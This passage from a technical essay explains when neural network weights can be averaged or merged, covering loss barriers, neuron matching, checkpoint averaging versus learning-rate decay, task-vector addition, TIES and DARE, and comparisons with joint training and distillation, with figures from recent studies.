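This also affects selection. If an owner uses copies of a model to grade thousands of its variants, the graders will tend to approve mistakes that they share with the variants. The scores become a less reliable measure of quality, and adding more copies of the same grader doesn't fix that. Automatic checks like those Xu and colleagues used avoid the problem for puzzles with a definite answer. For work without a definite answer, the owner needs graders with different faults, and the Colombian results suggest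 that buying models from several companies may not be enough.

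## Which models can be averaged, and what does averaging gain?

DiLoCo averages copies of a model that have usually trained apart for only a few hundred steps. People who merge models often want to average networks that have trained apart for much longer, or that share no training, but the average of two good networks may not work at all.

### How two good networks can make a useless one

A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and adds the two products:

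f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

This network copies its input. For an input of 3, the neurons produce 3 and 0, and the output is 3 − 0 = 3. For an input of −3, they produce 0 and 3, and the output is 0 − 3 = −3.

Now swap the neurons, so that each takes its two weights to the other's position. The network adds the same two products in a different order, so its output is unchanged for every input. But every number in its list of weights now has the opposite sign:

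| | Position 1, input weight | Position 1, output weight | Position 2, input weight | Position 2, output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average outputs zero for every input. Weighted averages closer to one of the originals also do badly. At a fraction α of the way from one version to the other, the output is (1 − 2α)²x, so a quarter of the way along, the network outputs only a quarter of the correct value.

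Ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the network computes the same function with any of them. Two networks trained from different random starts are very unlikely to end up with the same order, so weights at the same position usually have unrelated roles.

Averaging unrelated weights also shrinks them, because positive and negative values partly cancel. If the weights of two networks are independent, equally spread out and centred on zero, their averages are typically about 71% as large. Unless something in the network rescales the signal, each layer then weakens it by the same factor, leaving about 3% of its normal strength after ten layers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, corrected for this shrinkage each time they moved one trained network's weights towards another's.

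### The loss barrier and the common ancestor

The loss barrier measures how badly the networks between two models perform. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use a definition from Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2020):

barrier = max L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

L is the loss, and the maximum is over all values of α from 0 to 1. Song and Zheng subtract the loss of the worse model instead of the mean of the two losses, which gives the same result when both models have the same loss. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the models linearly connected. For the two-neuron network and its swapped version, if the loss is the squared error on an input of 1, it is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

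The barrier is never negative, because the line includes both of the original models, so engineers have to test separately whether averaging helps.

To study when barriers appear, Frankle's team copied an image classifier at different points in training, then trained both copies to the end on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training, the finished networks had a large barrier between them. The barrier almost disappeared when they waited until 3% of the way through training for a small classifier, or about 20% for a larger one.

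To average well, two models need a common ancestor that has already had some training; a shared random start isn't enough. One plausible reason is that early training settles what each neuron does, and later training mostly refines it.

Fine-tuned versions of one base model easily meet this condition, since the base has completed pre-training. But Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, warn that even these models may not end up in the same low-loss region. Frankle's copies also trained on the same data, while fine-tuned models often train on different data.

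Even checkpoints from a single run can be too far apart to average well. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, ByteDance researchers averaged checkpoints of a model that had seen only 204 billion tokens. When the checkpoints were 16 or 32 billion tokens apart, the average did worse than the latest checkpoint. These averages included checkpoints from about 50 billion tokens into training, and the model had changed a lot since then. Later in training, when the weights were changing less, the spacing made much less difference.

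There is no known formula for how far apart two models can be and still average well. The limit depends on how quickly they are changing and what they are learning.

### Matching neurons before averaging

If two networks differ mainly in the order of their neurons, a program can rearrange one of them before averaging. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed a well-known set of methods for this, called Git Re-Basin. One version works as follows:

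1. Run both networks on the same inputs and measure how strongly each neuron in one network correlates with each neuron in the same layer of the other.
2. Pair the neurons one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible. Standard algorithms can do this without trying every order.
3. Put one network's neurons in the new order, and rearrange the next layer's weights to fit, so that the network still computes the same function.
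4. Average the two networks.

In the two-neuron example, matching puts the swapped neurons back in their original positions, so the average is the original network. Matching is still a whole-model operation, because it only requires identifying which neurons behave alike, not understanding what they do.

Real networks don't learn exactly the same neurons, so some pairs match poorly. According to Kiss and colleagues, Git Re-Basin removed the barrier only in networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their own tests on the image classifier ResNet-20, large barriers remained after matching at normal and double width. Wider layers probably help because each neuron has more potential partners.

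Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, are harder to match. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds its results to those numbers. Verma and Elbayad explain that each layer's results must be in the same order as the numbers in the list, so one order has to suit every layer. In simpler networks, a program can choose the best order for each layer separately.

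The attention part of a transformer, which moves information between tokens, adds another restriction because its neurons work in groups called heads. Verma and Elbayad therefore found the best pairing of neurons within every possible pair of heads, then used the results to decide which heads to match. They tested this on all ten pairs of five BERT language models trained the same way from different random starts. Matching consistently gave lower barriers than plain averaging. Kiss and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Theus and colleagues with the first linear connection between separately trained transformers. Theus's team allowed a wider range of changes than reordering neurons.

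Merging three or more networks by matching them in pairs can produce contradictions. If network A is matched with B, B with C, and C with A, following one neuron's matches around the circle may lead to a different neuron in A. Crisostomi avoids this by matching all the networks to one shared order, so no single network has to serve as the reference.

Yao and colleagues instead looked for curved routes between separately trained networks. They found routes with low loss all the way for a model that generates pictures of flowers and for a small model that matches photographs with captions. Their method moves a few layers at a time and retrains the network after each move. The results show that good solutions can belong to one connected region, but they don't help with averaging, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

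The evidence here supports Bostrom's proviso that direct memory transfer needs a standard format. Matching is meant to create such a format for networks without a common ancestor, but it has so far worked mostly on networks that learned the same task from the same data.

Even a successful match can gain very little. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the normal width and matched them in 50 pairs. Moving each network 10% of the way towards its matched partner raised its accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without matching, the same move lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction made no difference. The gain therefore comes from the other network, but training a second network takes a lot of compute for such a small improvement.

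### Why averaging checkpoints helps

Most averaging in large language models uses checkpoints from a single training run, so their neurons already correspond. Each batch of data pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep jumping around good values instead of settling on them. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an image generator, describes how this made the test scores of nearby checkpoints rise and fall late in training, although the checkpoints were about equally capable overall.

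Suppose a model has one weight θ and a loss of ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Four checkpoints have weights of 3, −2, 1 and −1. Their losses are 4.5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.875. The average weight is 0.25, and its loss is 0.031, much lower than any checkpoint's.

For this loss, a simple equation holds for any set of checkpoints:

mean loss = loss at the average + ½ × variance

The variance is the mean squared distance of the checkpoints from their average. Here it is 3.69, so the equation becomes 1.875 = 0.031 + 1.844. Averaging removes the last term, which is the part of the loss due to variance.

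Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the checkpoints share. If they were at 2, 3, 3 and 4, their average would be 3, with a loss of 4.5. That is slightly better than their mean loss of 4.75, but the checkpoint at 2 has a loss of only 2. Similarly, early in training, when the model is still improving quickly, including older checkpoints makes the average worse than the latest one.

With many weights, both situations occur at once. Researchers often picture the loss as a river valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Training bounces from side to side while moving slowly along the floor, and averaging cancels much of the bouncing.

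Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, found this pattern in a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. The midpoint between consecutive checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, had a clearly lower loss than either checkpoint. They then averaged the latest eight checkpoints at each save. The loss fell steadily between one average and the next, as it would along the valley floor.

They also found that five consecutive averages lie almost on a straight line, with more than 94% of their variation in one direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each average shares seven of its eight checkpoints with the next. Even if the checkpoints followed a random walk in a high-dimensional space, about 96% of the variation among the averages would be in one direction.

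A better test is to continue along the line, past the newest average. Zhou and colleagues did this and reached a lower loss without further training. The method beat ordinary averaging in models of up to 2 billion weights and improved the test scores of a model with 12 billion.

### From Polyak averaging to model soups

The idea is older than modern neural networks. In 1992, Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky showed that when a method searches for the best value using noisy measurements, averaging its successive guesses can make the search about as efficient as possible in the long run.

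Pavel Izmailov and colleagues adapted this to neural networks in 2018 and called it stochastic weight averaging. They kept the learning rate fairly high late in training so that the weights would keep moving among good solutions, and averaged the weights at intervals.

In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one base model many times for the same task, with different settings such as the learning rate, and averaged the resulting models. They called the averages model soups. In one recipe, they added the models one at a time and kept each only if it didn't lower the soup's accuracy on held-out examples. One soup set a record of 90.94% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

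Until then, people with several good models usually either kept the best one or ran all of them and combined their answers, which is called an ensemble. Running an ensemble of ten models takes ten times as much compute as running a soup of the same ten.

*Trajectory Soup* (2026) combines the two kinds of averaging. It averages several checkpoints from each of several branches of a training run, for example four from each of three branches.

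### Averaging instead of lowering the learning rate

Developers usually stop the weights jumping around by lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which engineers call decay. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lower it only in the last part. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *WSM* that averaging checkpoints has nearly the same effect as decay.

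Start from a checkpoint θ₀, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the changes that training makes before each of the next three checkpoints. The average of all four is

θ₀ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

Averaging checkpoints equally makes later updates count for less, as if the learning rate had been falling steadily. Weighting the checkpoints unequally imitates other decay schedules. The equivalence is approximate, because a model trained with a lower learning rate would have passed through different weights and so received different updates.

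Averaging makes it easier to extend a training run than learning-rate decay does. A team that has lowered the learning rate normally has to go back to a checkpoint from before the decay if it wants to train for longer. Averaging leaves the original run unchanged, so the team can continue it and make a new average at any time.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group compared the two methods on a model with 16.3 billion weights, already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. They trained it further in two branches, each on 400 billion tokens of high-quality text. In one they lowered the learning rate, and in the other they kept it constant and averaged the checkpoints. The averaged model scored 63.95 overall on their tests, against 62.67 for the model with learning-rate decay.

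This 1.3-point lead comes from one pair of branches, so another pair might give a different result. For each method, the team also reported the checkpoint with the best test results, which may have inflated both scores. The averaged model did better on the tests but had a slightly higher loss on text, 0.697 against 0.675.

In a separate comparison, the team varied how many checkpoints it used from a stretch of 80 billion tokens:

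| Checkpoints in the average | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 60.33 |
| 2 | 62.77 |
| 4 | 63.36 |
| 8 | 63.78 |
| 16 | 63.63 |

Averaging two checkpoints gave about 70% of the largest gain. The length of training the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it.

ByteDance's researchers ran a similar comparison on a model with 13 billion weights. They branched it after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch on another 250 billion, decaying the learning rate in one and keeping it constant in the other. Averages of checkpoints from the constant branch performed much better than the decayed model at first and about as well later.

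They also report much larger gains over checkpoints that had neither treatment. On HumanEval, a programming test, averaging raised the 13-billion-weight model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 and a 100-billion-weight model's score from 54.3 to 61.6. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the models solved about 9 and 12 more, respectively. Developers would normally lower the learning rate before releasing a model, so they would have got most of this improvement without averaging.

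### Large models in 2026

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used checkpoint averages throughout the training of a model with 120 billion weights. NVIDIA trained the model on 25 trillion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant for the first 20 trillion and lowering it over the last 5 trillion. It saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and each time made three averages, using the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens.

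While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 tests. NVIDIA picked the best average using those same tests, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. The gap narrowed as the learning rate decayed and had almost closed by the end. NVIDIA still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as the base model for fine-tuning.

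NVIDIA also used the averages to measure progress with little computing. A checkpoint from the constant phase looks worse than it would after decay, so developers normally measure progress by branching the model and lowering the learning rate on the branch. *Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that four such branches would process about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the computing for the whole run.

In NVIDIA's experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion weights, averaging checkpoints did better than decaying the learning rate over about 500 billion tokens, but no better than decaying it over 1 or 1.5 trillion. NVIDIA tried only one way of weighting the checkpoints, so another might work for longer periods.

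In August 2026, the Korean company SK Telecom released a model with 688 billion weights, made by averaging the last six checkpoints of pre-training (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The checkpoints were 25 training steps apart and covered about 8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the pre-training data, and the newest counted most in the average. The company reports that the average was consistently better than any of the six, but doesn't say by how much.

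A German research consortium decided against averaging for Soofi S, a model with 31.6 billion weights. It tested 22 merges, which brought small gains in German, but kept an ordinary checkpoint from step 1,056,000 (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*).

The learning rate may explain why averaging helped Soofi S so little. By step 1,056,000, the model had trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens at 1% of its peak learning rate, so its weights were probably fluctuating very little. Lowering the learning rate to zero brought no clear improvement either. The learning rate for SK Telecom's model had fallen only to 10% of its peak, which would leave more noise for averaging to remove. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

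More complicated recipes don't necessarily do better. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) compared several ways of merging 25 checkpoints from a single run. TIES, a recipe designed to reduce conflicts between models with different skills, did worse than the last checkpoint alone, even with its best settings, while simple averages did well. Many of the conflicting changes within a single run are noise, and they cancel in a plain average.

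### Less noise or more ability?

Tian and colleagues tried averaging checkpoints from a period of learning-rate decay, and also tried decaying the learning rate after starting from an average. Neither combination improved the final model. If averaging and decay improved a model in different ways, using both should have worked better than using either alone. This result and the closing gap in NVIDIA's run are good evidence that averaging checkpoints mainly removes noise.

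It is less clear whether any advantage survives further training. ByteDance's researchers found that a model started from an average had slightly lower loss at first, but one started from an ordinary checkpoint caught up. After fine-tuning, the average gave no consistent benefit. In Ant Group's experiment, by contrast, the averaged model still led by 1.2 points after both models were fine-tuned the same way. If that lead is real, averaging may find somewhat better weights than decay, but the ByteDance result is a reason not to rely on this.

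The case that averaging adds something is stronger for model soups, because the best soups beat the best single model even though each model has finished its own fine-tuning. Separately fine-tuned models tend to make more varied errors than checkpoints saved close together, so more of those errors can cancel. But Wortsman's models had all learned the same task, and combining models with different skills is a harder test.

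Removing noise is still valuable when it takes minutes and could save a developer 16% of the computing for a training run. It is also more predictable than many coarse operations, because engineers can use the comparison with decay to predict large gains while the learning rate is high and small ones after it has fallen. But averages from a single run provide little evidence about Hinton's claim that digital minds can pool what they learn, because the newest checkpoint has already been trained on all the data used to train the older ones.

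## Does adding task vectors combine skills?

The models in a soup have all learned the same task, but someone who has fine-tuned one model for law and another for programming usually wants a single model that can do both. A plain average would apply each model's changes at only half strength. An engineer can choose a higher strength by adding task vectors to the base model, but both sets of changes then have to work in the same network.

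### Eight image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eight tasks, including recognising makes of car, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and land use in satellite photographs. They then added task vectors to the original CLIP and measured how much of each specialist copy's accuracy the combined model kept. For example, if a specialist got 90% of the pictures right and the combined model got 81%, the combined model had kept 90% of the specialist's accuracy.

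Models made by adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned separately on each task. The experiments also covered every larger combination, and the best model made from all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

This measure is generous because CLIP was already fairly accurate before any fine-tuning. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the eight-task test. In its largest CLIP model, accuracy averaged 64.4% before fine-tuning and 85.1% after all eight task vectors were added. The combined model had 88.8% of the specialists' accuracy but kept only about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. A smaller model kept about half.

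Ilharco's team also looked for useful task vectors in other people's models. They fine-tuned the language model T5 on four text tasks and found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They tried adding each model's task vector and kept the best for each task. The average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Analogies

Suppose a company wants to sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative, but only has labels for Amazon reviews. It can fine-tune one copy of a model to classify the Amazon reviews, another to predict their text, and a third to predict the text of Yelp reviews. It then estimates the task vector it lacks:

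τ_Yelp sentiment ≈ τ_Amazon sentiment + (τ_Yelp text − τ_Amazon text)

The difference in brackets is meant to capture how the language of the two sites differs. Ilharco and colleagues tested the analogy in both directions with three sizes of T5. It always beat a model fine-tuned only on the other site's labels. That model trailed one fine-tuned on the target site's labels by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the analogy closed between a fifth and four-fifths of that gap.

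They also used analogies to help CLIP recognise sketches or photographs of an object when they had no examples of it in that style. For instance, to estimate a task vector for sketched lions, they took the vector for sketched dogs, added the one for photographed lions and subtracted the one for photographed dogs. On average, this raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the original CLIP, about as much as collecting and labelling 100 examples. When they did have some labelled examples, fine-tuning worked better if it started from the edited model.

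### Why addition can work

The angle between two task vectors is one clue to whether adding them will combine their skills. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives zero. Adding one to a model then doesn't move it in the direction of the other. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were usually close to orthogonal, and suggested that this keeps interference low. The largest overlaps were between related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

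However, two random vectors with millions of entries are almost always nearly orthogonal too. Orthogonality also doesn't guarantee that the vectors' effects will add. In the two-weight example, the task vectors (0.4, 0.0) and (0.0, −0.5) were exactly orthogonal, yet their effects on the output didn't add.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave a more exact condition, which they call weight disentanglement. It holds if the output of the merged network splits into separate parts:

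f(x; θ_base + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T) + g₀(x)

Here f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ for input x, and each α is the scaling coefficient for one of the T task vectors. Each of the parts g₁ to g_T depends on a single task vector and is zero for inputs outside that vector's task. The last part, g₀, is zero for inputs from any of the tasks. Given an image of a traffic sign, such a network produces the same output as it would without the other task vectors. Given an input unrelated to any of the tasks, it behaves like the base model.

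The definition assumes that different tasks have different inputs. If one specialist answers every question in French and another answers every question in German, no merged model can keep both behaviours.

To measure how far a pair of tasks falls short of this ideal, the team counted how often adding the second task vector changed the model's answer on inputs from the first task, and vice versa. This measurement requires example inputs but no correct answers. In CLIP, such changes were rare when both coefficients were small and more common when the coefficients rose above 1. This helps explain why the best coefficients are usually below 1.

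A simpler theory was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost as if it were linear in them:

f(x; θ_base + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_base)

Here ∇f is how steeply the output changes with each weight. If this linear approximation were exact, the output changes from different task vectors would add up. To test this, the team applied the ordinary task vectors to the approximation instead of the real network. For the CLIP model B/32 with all eight vectors added, accuracy was 71.4% in the real network and 57.1% in the approximation, so addition in the real network relies on effects that the approximation leaves out.

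But when the team fine-tuned the linear version from the start, its task vectors combined better than ordinary ones. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the eight tasks.

| CLIP model | Before fine-tuning | Eight ordinary task vectors | Eight linear task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| L/14 (largest) | 64.4 | 85.1 | 88.5 |

Linearity alone isn't enough, because the task vector for digits could still change the output for cars. The base model must already separate the tasks to some degree. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found this separation in pre-trained networks but not in networks with random weights. This fits the finding that models average well only if their common ancestor has had some training.

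### When changes conflict

Suppose fine-tuning on one task raises a weight by 0.6 and fine-tuning on another lowers it by 0.5. Adding the two task vectors raises the weight by 0.1, which matches neither change. Scaling the sum doesn't help, because no single value of the weight suits both tasks.

TIES, a method that Prateek Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles such conflicts in three steps:

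1. Trim each task vector by setting all but its largest entries to zero, on the assumption that small changes are mostly noise.
2. For each weight, choose the sign (up or down) with the larger total change behind it.
3. Average the remaining changes that have the chosen sign, and ignore the others.

In this example with three models, the trimming step keeps the two largest entries of each task vector.

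| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of A | +0.60 | +0.02 | +0.40 |
| Task vector of B | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.03 |
| Task vector of C | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Plain sum | +0.05 | +0.82 | +0.57 |
| Plain average | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.19 |
| TIES | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.30 |

For weight 1, trimming removes C's small change. The total upward change is then 0.60 and the total downward change 0.50, so TIES keeps A's change in full and discards B's. B may therefore do worse than with the plain sum.

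Le Yu and colleagues introduced DARE, which reduces conflicts by setting a random share of each task vector's entries to zero and scaling up the rest to compensate. If it keeps 20% of the entries, it multiplies each by five, so the expected change to every weight stays the same. Two task vectors then both change a given weight only 4% of the time. The method depends on fine-tuning spreading each skill over so many weights that a random fifth of the changes is enough to preserve it.

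### Merging models found in the wild

Researchers often test these methods on models they have trained for clearly different tasks, but the models people share online may have training goals that overlap or conflict. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four language models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random sets of 2 to 12 versions using six methods and measured average accuracy on 16 tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

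Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their own base model, and the average version scored 1.1 points lower. Even so, adding the task vectors of several versions reliably helped:

| Models merged | Merges that beat the base | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 points |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 points |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 points |

None of the more complicated methods did this reliably by itself. The average gain from TIES never exceeded 0.2 points, and two methods that reshape the combined changes lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 5.4 points with 12 models.

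This isn't a strong test of TIES, because Hitit and colleagues multiplied its combined change by only 0.1, a setting they chose after preliminary experiments. Their formula for TIES also divides by the total number of models, including those whose changes it discarded. The TIES merges therefore probably stayed too close to the base model to gain or lose much.

For three of the four base models, the sum of 12 task vectors also beat the best single fine-tuned version. But for two of those three, the best version scored below the base model, and for the third it scored only 0.1 points above. One fine-tuned version of the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, beat the base model by about two points, and no merge of four or more models matched that version.

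The tests covered general ability, so they don't show how much of each specialist's skill the merged model kept. A gain of one point may come mostly from averaging out damage from separate rounds of fine-tuning. Hitit and colleagues say their additions effectively average the task vectors, which supports this explanation.

### How many specialists to merge

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a rule that predicts the result of a merge. They trained nine specialists, in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming, from each of seven base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They then made 10,866 merged models by four methods, including TIES and DARE, and measured their loss. For a base model with N weights and k merged specialists, the average loss closely followed

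loss = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L∞(N) is the value the loss approaches as k grows, A(N) determines how much merging more specialists can lower the loss, and b is a small correction.

The 1/k pattern arises for the same reason that averaging checkpoints helps. The average of k task vectors has 1/k the variance of a single vector, and the loss due to variance shrinks with it. L∞(N) is the loss that averaging can't remove.

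If b is zero, five specialists give 90% of the improvement from going from one to nine. Wang and colleagues measured 85% with five and 90% with six. They could predict the rest of a curve from the results for one, two and four specialists, so a team can use those results to decide whether to train more.

Larger base models helped much more than better merging methods. The average loss with all nine specialists merged fell from 0.739 for the smallest base model to 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights. The four methods differed by only about 2% with eight specialists merged in the 32-billion-weight model.

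The law predicts the average result of merging random sets of specialists with equal weights. A particular set can do better or worse, although the spread shrinks as k grows. The law also covers only loss on text. Scores on practical tests were noisier and stopped improving earlier, often after about three specialists.

### How long to train the specialists

Developers usually stop fine-tuning a specialist model when its loss on held-out examples is lowest. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested whether this is also the best time to merge. They fine-tuned specialists in mathematics, programming, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety from three base models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They saved each specialist at points from a quarter to five times the usual training time, and merged those saved at the same relative point.

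The best training time for the specialists depended on the merging method. Plain averages worked best with specialists trained for a quarter to three-quarters of the usual time, and their scores fell by 14 to 23 points when training continued to five times the usual time. TIES worked best with overtrained specialists, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with specialists trained for the usual time.

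Song and Zheng give a bound that helps explain the result for averages. The loss of the average of two models can exceed the mean of their losses by at most

(M / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where M is the greatest curvature of the loss and the last factor is the squared distance between the models. If further training doubles that distance, the possible damage quadruples. Kozodoi and colleagues did find that loss barriers between specialists grew with training. They think TIES can tolerate this because overtraining adds many small or conflicting changes, which TIES throws away.

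The choice of method made a large difference to how often the merged models refused harmful requests. With the largest base model, the best plain average refused 25.5% of them and the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. A plain average of five models applies the safety specialist's changes at a fifth of their strength, whereas TIES can keep a change in full if no other specialist made a large change to the same weight. Someone who merges a safety-trained model with four others should therefore test the merged model's refusals, even if its other scores look good.

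TIES looks much better here than in Hitit's study, probably because the specialists had clearly different jobs and the settings let TIES change the base model more. An earlier study by Horoi and colleagues also found that overtraining harmed TIES and DARE in smaller models of other kinds. So it is worth testing the advice to overtrain specialists on a particular model before relying on it.

### Joint training and distillation

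The two main alternatives to merging are training one model on all the tasks together and distilling several specialists into one model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on four base models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

They trained the specialists by reinforcement learning. The three specialists in one group had distinct skills: mathematics, following instructions, and querying a database as an agent. The specialists in the other group were all agents, for online shopping, database queries and household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers scored each combined model by how much of the specialists' improvement over the base model it recovered, so 0% means no better than the base model and 100% means as good as the specialists. They also tested the combined models on tasks that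 the specialists had not been trained on.

In the simpler kind of distillation, the new model trains on successful answers that the specialists have already written. In on-policy distillation, the new model writes its own answers and the specialists score each token. The table shows averages over the four base models.

| Method | Distinct skills | Three kinds of agent | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
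| Merging | 96.6% | 87.9% | −2.7 points |
| Joint training | 97.8% | 99.4% | −1.1 points |
| Distillation from written answers | 96.8% | 97.2% | −3.6 points |
| On-policy distillation | 97.4% | 97.5% | −2.5 points |

When the skills were distinct, merging did almost as well as the alternatives. It fell behind on the three kinds of agent, perhaps because similar tasks rely on more of the same weights but need different changes to them. Averaged over both groups, merging recovered 99.0% with the largest base model and 87.3% with the smallest.

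Hanson worried that combining specialists would produce a mediocre generalist, and in some cases it does. The three agents merged from a base model with about 3 billion weights recovered only 77.6%, while the same kinds of agent merged at 8 billion weights recovered 99.0%. However, these specialists had trained for far less than the subjective year in Hanson's example, and on much narrower subjects than law.

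Merging takes far less computation than the alternatives. Computing a merge took minutes on ordinary processors, though choosing its settings required some testing on specialised chips. For the 8-billion-weight model with distinct skills, distillation from written answers took 26 chip-hours of training and on-policy distillation took 383. These figures exclude the computation the specialists used to write the answers. Joint training did best in the comparison, but changing the training for one skill may force the team to adjust the whole run, whereas a team with separate specialists can replace just one.

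Several leading developers have chosen distillation despite the cost. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as models made with on-policy distillation from several specialists. They list MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash as made with the simpler kind.

### Merging stages of one training run

Specialists don't have to be trained separately. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-weight model in four stages: mathematics, web search, customer service for online shops, and following instructions. They also trained a separate specialist for each skill. By the end of the four stages, the model had lost much of its ability in mathematics and search, and the team tried several ways to recover it. The table gives scores on one test of each skill.

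| Model | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Separate specialists | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Average of the four stages | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Distillation from written answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |

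Merging did badly here, but the design put it at a disadvantage. The team averaged the checkpoints from the ends of the four stages instead of adding the task vectors of separate specialists. An equal average of checkpoints from one run gives less weight to later changes. Here it kept all of the weight changes from the mathematics stage, three-quarters of those from the search stage, half from the customer-service stage and a quarter from the instruction stage. The average scored higher than the final model on the first two skills and lower on the last two, as these proportions would suggest. The experiment is good evidence against averaging the stages of a run equally, but weaker evidence about adding independent task vectors.

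The best overall result came from keeping some weights separate for each skill. After distillation, the team trained a small add-on for each skill and a router that chooses among the add-ons for each request. This model scored 21.0, 49.7, 32.9 and 85.0. Hanson's tax and patent specialists could work the same way, sharing most of their weights and keeping a small separate part for each subject. The separate parts make the system slightly larger and more complicated.

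### Choosing the proportions

Even with suitable specialist models, someone has to choose how much of each task vector to add. Most teams try several values and keep the one that scores best, which works only if the test is sensitive enough to detect the differences between them.

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VibeTraining-Bench*, gave AI agents a base model with 9 billion weights, eight chips and up to 24 hours to improve its performance on a given kind of task. One agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked on tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. It trained two models that each solved 10 of 50 practice tasks, and then mixed their weights:

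| Share of first model | Share of second model | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 5 |

The score more than halved when the mixture moved a twentieth of the way from one model towards the other, but chance explains this at least as well as the change in weights does. The models attempted each task once, with tokens sampled at random. If a model's true success rate is 20%, its score out of 50 will typically vary by about three tasks between runs. The lead of 12 over the original 10 is well within that range. The gap between 12 and 5 is larger, but the agent also tried other mixtures and versions, and a search over several noisy scores tends to turn up extreme ones.

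The agent would have needed roughly 1,700 attempts with each model to tell a success rate of 24% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence. It submitted the 0.25/0.75 mixture, which solved 13.5% of a separate set of test tasks, compared with 8.9% for the system it had started from. Most or all of that improvement may have come from the training before the merge.

### When addition is the sensible choice

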